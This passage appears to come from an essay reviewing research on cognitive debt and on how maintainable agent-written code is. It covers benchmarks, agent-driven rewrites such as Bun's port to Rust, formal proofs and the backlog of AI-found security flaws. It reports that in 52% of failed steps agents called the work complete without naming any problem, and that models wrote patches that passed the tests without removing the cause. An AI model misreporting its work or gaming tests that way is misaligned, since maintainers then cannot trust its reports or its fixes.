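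*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 articles, posts and reports, most of them by practitioners. The recurring complaint is that nobody notices the loss of understanding while the code works and the tests pass, until a change or an outage requires someone to explain the system. Writers describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and reviewers who approve changes they haven't fully read. One claims that a ten-minute fix becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system.

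That 24-fold increase is one writer's illustration, and it is far larger than any experiment has measured. The review selected sources because they discuss cognitive debt, so it can't show how common the problem is. The sources also aren't fully independent, because many of them respond to Storey's first post on the subject, and their number peaked in the month after it. They are still good evidence of how the problem appears at work and of what future studies should measure.

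### How much of a system a team has to know

No team has understood all of its system. Developers have long relied on libraries they never read and on colleagues who know the parts they don't. Storey accepts this and asks only that a team's members together understand enough to change the system safely.

A simple model shows what could upset that arrangement. Suppose each of $n$ engineers understands a random share $u$ of the modules. The share that nobody understands is then

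$$(1 - u)^n$$

With five engineers who each understand 30% of the system, the result is 17%. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Share each engineer understands | Share nobody understands |
|---|---|---|
| Five engineers | 30% | 17% |
| Each understands a tenth less | 27% | 21% |
| Each understands a quarter less | 22.5% | 28% |
| The team shrinks to three | 30% | 34% |
| The codebase doubles, and each engineer knows as many modules as before | 15% | 44% |

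A tenth is roughly the drop in errors found in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, and a quarter is the drop in scores on Anthropic's quiz. Neither study measured the share of a system that someone knows, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Real teams also divide up a system deliberately, which leaves smaller gaps in their knowledge than dividing it at random would.

Even so, the model suggests that the experiments have studied the smaller part of the problem, which is how much less people understand of each piece of code. In the model, making the same people responsible for twice as much code does more damage, as does replacing five engineers with three who use agents. Both can happen even if every engineer uses AI in the most careful way that Shen and Tamkin observed.

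### Not learning a system, and losing a skill

An engineer who struggles to repair an AI-written program may never have learned how that program works, or may have become worse at repairing programs in general. Both feel the same to the engineer, and practitioners who write about their skills fading rarely separate them. But a good engineer who doesn't know a system can study it for a few weeks, while one who can no longer debug will have trouble with every system.

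Almost all the evidence here is about people failing to learn. Anthropic's trial tested how well people picked up something new, and the other experiments tested knowledge of a particular program. None of them tested whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. To test that, researchers would have to give the same engineers unfamiliar programs to repair without AI, before and after many months of delegating. Vella and Blincoe's six-month study asked engineers for their impressions but didn't test their skills. Research on pilots and doctors provides better evidence on skill loss.

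*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same distinction between skills people already have and skills they are still forming. It also describes two large trials outside software with opposite results. Among about a thousand secondary-school students, access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In the other trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. The likely explanation is that people learn when they do the practising, although neither trial tested this directly.

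In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who started with more knowledge of web programming understood their finished code better, with either the agent or the chatbot. But with the agent, their websites were no more accurate than those of novices. A manager who sees only the finished work therefore can't tell which engineers could repair it.

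## Whether machine-written code is harder to maintain

If agents write code that is hard to change, every later repair will cost more, whoever makes it. Studies seem to contradict each other on whether they do. Some find that agents' code causes more trouble than people's, and others find that it causes the same amount or less.

### How to measure maintainability

Maintainability is how easily a person or machine can later change code correctly. The easiest way to measure it is with static metrics, which a tool computes from the program's text without running it. One of the oldest is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function. A function with no decisions scores 1, and each "if" adds one.

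Static metrics can miss things that matter to a maintainer. In *Echoes of AI*, an experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), one developer used AI to add 10,788 lines to a small web application, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The resulting code got the second-highest score in its phase on CodeHealth, a metric that deducts points for known bad patterns and averages the score over files. About 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a large library, but someone still has to keep them up to date.

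Researchers can also follow code in real projects by counting reverts, where a team undoes a change, and measuring churn, which is how often people modify code soon after it is written. Churn is hard to interpret, because people may keep changing a file to fix its faults or to add features that users want. Low churn is also ambiguous, since engineers may leave a file alone because it works well or because they are afraid to change it.

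The most direct way to measure maintainability is to ask someone to make the next change, then record whether they succeed and how long they take. The change has to be the same for both versions of the code, because otherwise a harder task will look like worse code.

### Code that people wrote with an assistant

Borg and colleagues used this method with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes if the first developer had used AI and 173 minutes if not.

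The paper's first version described this as a modest speedup, but its latest version reports no significant difference. The data are compatible with anything from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, which means many of the times are their own estimates. The experiment is fair evidence against a large harm, but it could easily have missed a small one.

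The study took place in late 2024, and developers mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Developers have to look at an assistant's suggestions before fitting them into a program, so the result is weak evidence about code that an agent writes alone.

### The same change on human code and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested code that agents did write alone. Their method turns an existing benchmark problem into two tasks:

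1. They take a real project as it stood before its developers fixed a known problem, and delete the contents of the functions involved.
2. An agent writes those functions again.
3. They keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original passed and doesn't already solve the known problem.
4. The agent then tries to solve the problem twice, starting once from the developers' functions and once from its own.

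The second task and its tests are the same both times, so the only planned difference is who wrote the underlying functions. Patel and colleagues ran four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer problems on its own code, by 1.0 to 13.1 percentage points. In the other four, it did equally well or better, but the largest gain, 6.2 points, came from a set of only 16 problems. The average loss was about 8 points for tasks that restructured code and 4 points for bug fixes.

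The method slightly favours human code, because the project's developers wrote the final tests with their own functions in mind. For example, a test may expect the exact error that the original function produced. Each combination also ran only once per problem, so chance accounts for some of the differences.

Patel and colleagues then looked at 405 cases where the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In about 65% of them, it succeeded on the human version. Four static metrics of the rewritten functions, including cyclomatic complexity and length, did not predict which version the agent would succeed on. Behavioural drift, their term for small differences in what the code does that no existing test catches, was a better predictor. If the agent's functions checked inputs or handled errors differently from the originals, the odds of success on only the human version were 1.83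 times as high.

Suppose the online shop has a function that looks up a customer's country. The original stops with an error if the country is missing, but the agent's version returns an empty value. Every test passes because none covers a customer without a country. The next agent adds a customs charge for orders from abroad, and the code now treats customers with no country on file as domestic. The function may be short and tidy, so a complexity score would not reveal the problem.

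Drift still explains only a small part of the gap. Even with all the other factors included, the statistical model predicted the winner only slightly better than chance. An AI model acting as judge traced the failed test to drift in about a fifth of the cases it examined, and the causes of most of the other failures are unknown.

In October 2026, a second experiment gave a clearer explanation. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three changes, built from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The experiment tested five agent systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

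Pan and colleagues found that agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code than when they worked on developers' code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, agents succeeded on 33.6% of tasks on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own.

Most of this loss came from faults that the agents had already left in the code. In 68% of cases, the agent's code was failing tests of earlier changes before the new task began. The agents never saw those tests, and nobody asked them to repair the faults. Only 1.9% of these cases ended with everything working. Where the agent's earlier code passed, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. The estimated difference is 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code, with a margin of error from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points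 better.

This seems to conflict with the results of Patel and colleagues, who found a loss even though their agents' code had passed the earlier tests. One reason may be that the two experiments used different kinds of projects. Half the projects in the second experiment had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and a typical change touched 17 lines, while the 13.1-point loss in the first came from larger changes to professional codebases. Hidden differences in behaviour probably do more harm when more code depends on that behaviour.

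Most of the measured harm comes from code that does the wrong thing, which better tests could catch, and less from code that works but is awkward to build on. However, both experiments used agents to make the later change, and a human maintainer might struggle much more with awkward code.

### What happens over longer chains

Real programs go through far more than three changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programs to write and then extend, in a total of 196 steps. The instructions describe only what each program must do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later steps. In one task, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, then new kinds of search, then three further languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

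Orlanski and colleagues tracked two static metrics. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function $f$ gets a weight,

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $CC$ is its cyclomatic complexity and $SLOC$ its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large one has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160 / 240, or 67%.

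That is close to the 68% average for the agents' programs, compared with 34% for 473 human-led Python projects. Average verbosity was 44% for the agents' programs and 19% for the human-led projects. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, but also in 53% of the human-led projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps by adding nearly identical branches for each new option.

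The comparison with people is rough. The agents were building new programs in a few large steps, while many of the human projects were mature. Orlanski and colleagues also based the 137 patterns partly on waste they had seen in agents' code, so the patterns may detect an agent's bad habits better than a person's.

It is also unclear whether the untidiness did any harm. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid these patterns, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human figure, but the share of steps that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share should have risen if tidier code had made the later steps much easier, unless the extra instructions themselves made the model worse at the task. GPT-5.5's 14.8% was the highest of the 15 models, and no model completed a whole program without a failure.

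Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues in which agents work through 98 connected milestones from real projects. According to *Agentic Software* (2026), pass rates fell from 80% on isolated tasks to 38% in continuous work, and 38% was the best result among 12 frontier models. The drop shows that single-task benchmarks overstate how well agents do in continuous work. It doesn't show that agents' code is worse than people's, because no run had agents continue from human code at each milestone.

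*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) ran a similar test on nine of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, using 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then update it to version 5.5, one release at a time. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of individual steps, but it passed every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts.

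Much of that difference arises because one failed step makes the whole chain count as a failure. Across all nine models, the share of attempts with no failures so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last fifth. The pass rate for individual steps fell much less, from 40.7% to 27.8%, perhaps because later steps are harder.

Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Inherited faults probably explain part of this gap, because the tests for most steps also check earlier behaviour. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete without naming any problem, so the next step began with unreported faults. But some tasks are hard throughout, and those would produce the same pattern even if each step began with perfect code. Zeng and colleagues had no runs on human code to separate the two explanations.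 Researchers have compared only older models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, with human developers in this way.

### Agents' code in real projects

In these benchmarks, nobody reviews an agent's work before the next step. In most software projects, an author submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 37,623 GitHub pull requests from five agents and from people working on some of the same projects. The table gives the share of pull requests that maintainers merged, calculated from Kraishan's counts, and the share of merged changes that they reverted within 90 days.

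| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, and they did so in opposite directions, so they differed more from each other than either did from people. An average for "AI code" would mostly describe Codex, which made about three-quarters of the agents' merged changes in this comparison. Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a pattern that often signals a security hole (2.9% against 4.6%).

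Kraishan found no agent whose code needed more follow-up work per line than people's. That measure is weaker than the revert rate, because it divides the number of later changes to a file by the size of the original pull request. If a file changes five times in 90 days, a 50-line pull request scores ten times as high as a 500-line one. Claude Code scored lowest, but its pull requests were also by far the largest, with a median of 495 lines.

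The revert rates have a similar weakness. Maintainers left nearly half of Devin's pull requests and more than half of Copilot's unmerged, so only changes that had survived review could be reverted. People also choose which jobs to give an agent. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-defined work such as documentation, tests and library updates. When they compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, the agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

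Both studies started from the same collection of pull requests, so neither independently confirms the other. Their data end in July and November 2025, before the current generation of agents. The studies suggest that agents' changes held up about as well as people's when developers picked suitable tasks and maintainers could reject the results. They provide much less evidence about agents that merge their own work.

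Even if each machine-written change is as good as a person's, a project can become harder to maintain because many more changes arrive. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) studied whole projects, matching 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It compared how the two groups changed over the same months, so that trends affecting all projects would cancel out.

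In a study by He and colleagues, projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month after adopting Cursor as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed up. The researchers also found that projects slowed down after warnings and complexity had risen, which suggests that projects gained some of their early speed in ways that slowed later work.

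More code usually brings more warnings, but complexity rose even after He and colleagues adjusted for the pace of development. Fading enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of the slowdown. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and most were small, with a median of three contributors. Such small teams may have had little time to review code arriving several times as fast as before.

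Complexity predicted a slowdown in the study by He and colleagues but predicted nothing in Patel and colleagues' experiment. Both results can be right. Patel and colleagues compared how an agent changed two versions of a few functions, which can't differ much in complexity. The study by He and colleagues measured complexity that had built up across whole projects, where people still did much of the work. Complexity may slow people more than it slows agents, which would matter most to a team that has to work without its agent.

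### Whether small losses add up

A loss of a few points per change sounds minor. By the earlier cost formula, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% raises the cost of an accepted change by only 6%, provided that reviewers catch every failure. The loss matters more when nobody checks the work between steps. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

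$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose an agent makes ten changes in a row, each of which it would get right 90% of the time on human code. The first change starts from human code, and the rest build on the agent's own. These figures are invented, but the losses in the last row, 4 points at the second step and 8 at the third, are close to what Pan and colleagues measured.

| Effect of building on its own code | Success rate at the tenth step | Chance that all ten succeed |
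|---|---|---|
| No loss | 90% | 35% |
| Steady loss of 5 points | 85% | 21% |
| Loss grows by 4 points at every step | 54% | 3% |

The difference between the last two rows is very large, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The growing loss is extrapolated from only two measurements, at the second and third changes. Pan and colleagues compared agents' code with human code over at most three changes, and the longer benchmarks include no such comparison. The results from Pan and colleagues also suggest that the loss mostly disappears once the earlier tests pass. If so, a reviewer or a good set of tests could clear the accumulated loss at any step, and the first row would apply from there.

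*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a much larger test but reports no results yet. The researchers intend to have agents redo past repairs from a pool of up to 628,000 recorded issues, then compare how technical debt grows from release to release in the agents' version and the developers'. They will measure that debt with static metrics, which poorly predicted whether an agent's next change would succeed. Zeng and colleagues propose a more direct test for their own benchmark, which is to start each step from a correct reference solution as well as from the agent's code and see how much of the decline remains.

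## Whether machines can maintain what machines build

Most of the measured harm from agents' code comes from faults that nobody caught when the code was added. If agents could find and repair those faults, a team could get by with much less understanding of its system.

### The case that people will need to understand less

Naur's programmers had to keep the theory of a program in their heads, because a newcomer to a large codebase needs weeks to study it. An agent can search the same codebase in minutes and explain any part of it. OpenAI describes agents that query a running program's logs, change the code, restart the program, test its screens and repeat the cycle, sometimes for more than six hours on one task. The company's engineers keep the team's knowledge in the repository (the shared store of a project's code and documents), where later agents can read it.

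People have also always relied on machinery they don't understand. *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* calls abstraction "a license to forget", because somebody who writes an app can't keep the compiler, the operating system and the physics of the chip in mind. When programmers moved from machine instructions to compiled languages, they stopped thinking about one layer and started thinking about a higher one. On this view, agents are the next such step, and cognitive debt is like a mortgage, risky but often worth taking on.

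If code becomes too muddled to repair, an agent could also rewrite it from scratch. Software companies used to dread rewrites, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why they overran. While one group spends nine months on the new version, colleagues keep adding features to the old one. The new version has to catch up, which can stretch the nine months to more than two years. A rewrite that takes days avoids most of this delay.

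### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and many of Bun's bugs came from memory being released too early, twice or never. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

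Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released. At least one outsider, Willison, has checked part of the story. He searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, so the new version was already running on users' machines.

The port had unusually good tests. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests, which made more than a million checks. Sumner didn't delete or skip any tests, and merged the port only after they all passed on all six platforms.

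Claude did most of the reviewing. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory while another library was still using it. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching such faults, and read many of the new files alongside the Zig originals. When agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

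The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed a year. At $120 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each, their work would have cost $720,000, more than four times as much. But the team would never have paid for a year of rewriting, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs.

By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that used to work but now failed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, both languages let a programmer check an assumption while the program runs. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but the Rust command the agents chose leaves that code out of the version users receive. In one place the program also needed that code for something else, so a feature for reloading web pages worked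 in test builds but sometimes failed for users.

In another regression, an agent set a limit to a temporary value and added a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but no later phase did. The number of filenames that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and large projects crashed. The tests and the AI reviewers had missed both faults. However, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release.

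*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) calls the port a cautionary tale about what passing tests prove, and points to 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler relaxes some of its checks. Sumner puts the unsafe code at about 4% of the total. Most of the blocks are single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries, and Sumner expects their number to fall. Rust's protection against memory errors therefore covers most but not all of the new code.

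According to Sumner, anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code, because the agents kept its structure almost line for line. If so, the team still understands the program, and Bun is only weak evidence that human understanding matters less. Sumner, who was in charge, had written the first version alone, spent three hours with Claude on how to translate each pattern, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. As the team now reworks the code into more typical Rust, the code will become less like the version people know.

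### GitHub: 800,000 lines and no complete reading

GitHub's port is more informative about code that people haven't read. The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agent, and the team wanted a version that programs in six languages could include directly. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the runtime's move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub thinks the move would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The introduction to Toub's account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

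The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests and says the team relied on automated tests and human review. If a new component failed, the cause would be easier to find because only a small part of the system had changed since the last release.

By Toub's accounting, the project took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his time, not counting the colleagues who connected the runtime to other programs and reviewed the work. Jovanović (2026) states in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. This is unsurprising, since reading them at an assumed 400 lines an hour would take 2,000 hours. At $120 an hour, that would cost $240,000, twice as much as the tokens.

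It is too early to know everything the port broke. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the hidden behaviour of an old system, and such faults can go unnoticed until a customer does something rare. Toub and the reviewers can presumably explain what each component is for, since they knew the TypeScript version. But an engineer called out at night may be the first person to read some of the Rust code.

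### Everyday maintenance of old systems

In both ports, the old program supplied the correct output for any input. An agent that fixes a bug or adds a feature has no such reference, because its task is to change what the program does.

Microsoft tried this harder kind of work for ten months, using GitHub's Copilot agent on the .NET runtime, which has millions of lines of code and supports many other programs. According to a summary by daily.dev, maintainers merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. The success rate was highest for cleaning up and removing code, at 84.7%, and lowest for making code faster, at 54.5%. The overall rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% once the team gave the agent proper instructions for setting up the project. The agent was good at well-defined mechanical tasks but poor at judging the architecture, and reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

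Many organisations have much less to give an agent than the .NET team had. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, points out that the repository of an old system no longer fully describes how the system behaves. Other teams may depend on a quirk that no file mentions. For example, a payroll program might send its totals with a trailing space because a bank's computer rejected totals without one in 2009. An agent that reads the whole program will find the space but won't learn that the bank's computer required it.

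Microsoft advertised a job with the target "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise multi-million-line systems in months, and he worries that board members will believe it. Bun's port beat Microsoft's target rate, but Bun had a million checks and its original author in charge, and the old systems that trouble governments and banks often have neither.

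### Whether agents are like compilers

Almost all programmers have stopped reading the machine instructions that compilers produce, and they lost little by stopping. Three properties of compilers made this reasonable.

| Property | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined meaning | A language standard fixes what most programs should do | A request in English leaves many cases open |
| Repeatable output | The same source and settings normally give the same result | The same request can give different code each time |
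| Readable source | People keep the source and can discard the output | People keep the output and often discard the request |

The first difference matters most. If the instructions for the online shop specify free delivery "except abroad", the agent has to decide whether an overseas territory counts as abroad, and the code will run either way. A compiler doesn't have to make this choice, because a programmer has already made it in the source code.

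Repeatable output is easier to add, because a provider could make a model give the same answer to identically worded requests. But changing one word of a request could still change unrelated parts of the program, so repeatability would help less than it seems to.

As for the third property, people can easily read an agent's code, unlike machine instructions. A team that stops reading that code gives up the only exact description of what its program does, which compiler users never did.

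Compilers also have many users, so a fault in one soon shows up and a single repair fixes it for everybody. Code that an agent has just written for one firm has no other users. Compilers still have bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown ones, found by feeding randomly generated programs to widely used compilers. Programmers can trust a tool with bugs if they know what it should do and can tell when it fails.

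### Regenerating code instead of repairing it

A team could use agents more like compilers by keeping a written specification and generating new code from it whenever the software has to change. *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* accepts that agents aren't reliable enough for this in most cases, but argues that it already works for some kinds of apps. A trip planner for one family holiday is a good candidate, because nobody depends on its quirks and the family will soon stop using it.

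Rewriting a program from its specification is much riskier when the program has been in use for years. *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business* (Babushka, 2026) describes working code as a record of every bug that somebody hit and fixed. An odd delay before a retry may be there because of an outage ten years ago. If the specification doesn't mention the outage, the new code will lack the delay, and users will hit the bug again.

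Suppose users rely on 5,000 details of a program's behaviour, and the specification and tests cover 4,900 of them. Repairing one function puts few of the other 100 at risk, but regenerating the program can change any of them, and different ones each time. To add the missing details to the specification, the team first has to discover them, and by then the specification may be nearly as long as the code.

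An old program that still runs can supply those details. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin for rewriting code whose original developer has left. The plugin runs the old and new versions on identical inputs and compares the results. It also plants defects in the code to see whether the tests catch them, which is a good way to find weak tests. However, the comparison preserves the old program's mistakes because it treats every result of the old version as correct.

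### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A test tries one input at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In the autumn of 2026, AI greatly extended the range of proofs that anyone can write. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

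Nobody has to read all 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true, because a small program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it too. This version is more than 200 times shorter, but it did not make the theorem more certain.

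People still have to read the statement and its definitions. If somebody had defined the Riemann zeta function wrongly, the computer would have accepted a correct proof of a different theorem. The risk is small here because the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means.

Software is different because stating what to prove is often the hard part. The theorem is that a program meets its specification, and no short, agreed specification covers everything a payroll system should do. The best early successes were programs with clear duties. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that about 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The proof took some 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of skilled work. Agents that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should make such proofs far cheaper, but someone will still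 need to decide what each program should do.

The team behind Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may use which data, took a more practical approach. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) explains that the team wrote a simple model of the system, proved properties of the model, and then compared it with the real program on large numbers of random inputs. The proofs exposed 4 bugs and the testing another 21. The proofs cover only the model, so the team still needs the tests to check that the program customers use matches it.

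Errors can also lie outside the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs. These came from wrong assumptions about parts the proofs didn't cover, such as the operating system and the network.

Proofs can replace understanding for part of maintenance. If a team has proved that no customer can see another's orders, an agent can keep changing the code, and the checker will reject any version for which the proof fails. But when Naur's payroll company introduces a new bonus, somebody has to decide whether it counts as overtime or ordinary salary. A checker can enforce that decision only after someone has written it into the specification.

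### Where upkeep backs up

Security repairs are the largest real-world test of machine maintenance, and so far agents find flaws much faster than anyone fixes them. Companies got Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in important software. By May, Anthropic had also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the public ledger as it stood on 2 November.

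| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claimed in total | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Left without duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The breakdown comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck. It also reports that Anthropic's claimed total rose by 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to fix the 4,866 flaws they already know about.

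More flaws must have been fixed than the ledger shows. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair flaws in their own products, which the ledger leaves out. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the 217 fixes in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repairs in September, when the ledger had 202. But even several times 217 fixes would leave most of the reports open.

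Judging the reports takes much of the time. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000, and it called itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers do this work themselves. By early November, maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of its reports. They found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

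A maintainer has to know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, and whether the project ever promised to be safe when used that way. Both questions concern the theory of the program, and much of the answer may be outside the repository. If each report took an hour, 4,866 reports would take more than two years of full-time work, much of it by unpaid volunteers.

Agents could help more if people could trust their repairs. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under many conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else. Few repairs met this standard. The models often blocked only some of the exploits, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the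 cause. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose complex flaws, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. Newer models may also do better on the complex ones.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled.

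Hurrying to fix flaws causes its own problems. On 21 October the developers of PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their own sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left open, but SC Media UK (2026) knew of no mass attack. In this case people repaired the software in time, though some service was lost.

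In mid-November a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, found no evidence that the outages were connected or that AI or a cyberattack had caused them. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Organisations can break their own systems by installing a patch immediately, but waiting to test it gives attackers more time. The choice is easier if they know what else depends on the patched part.

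### When one model writes, tests and reviews

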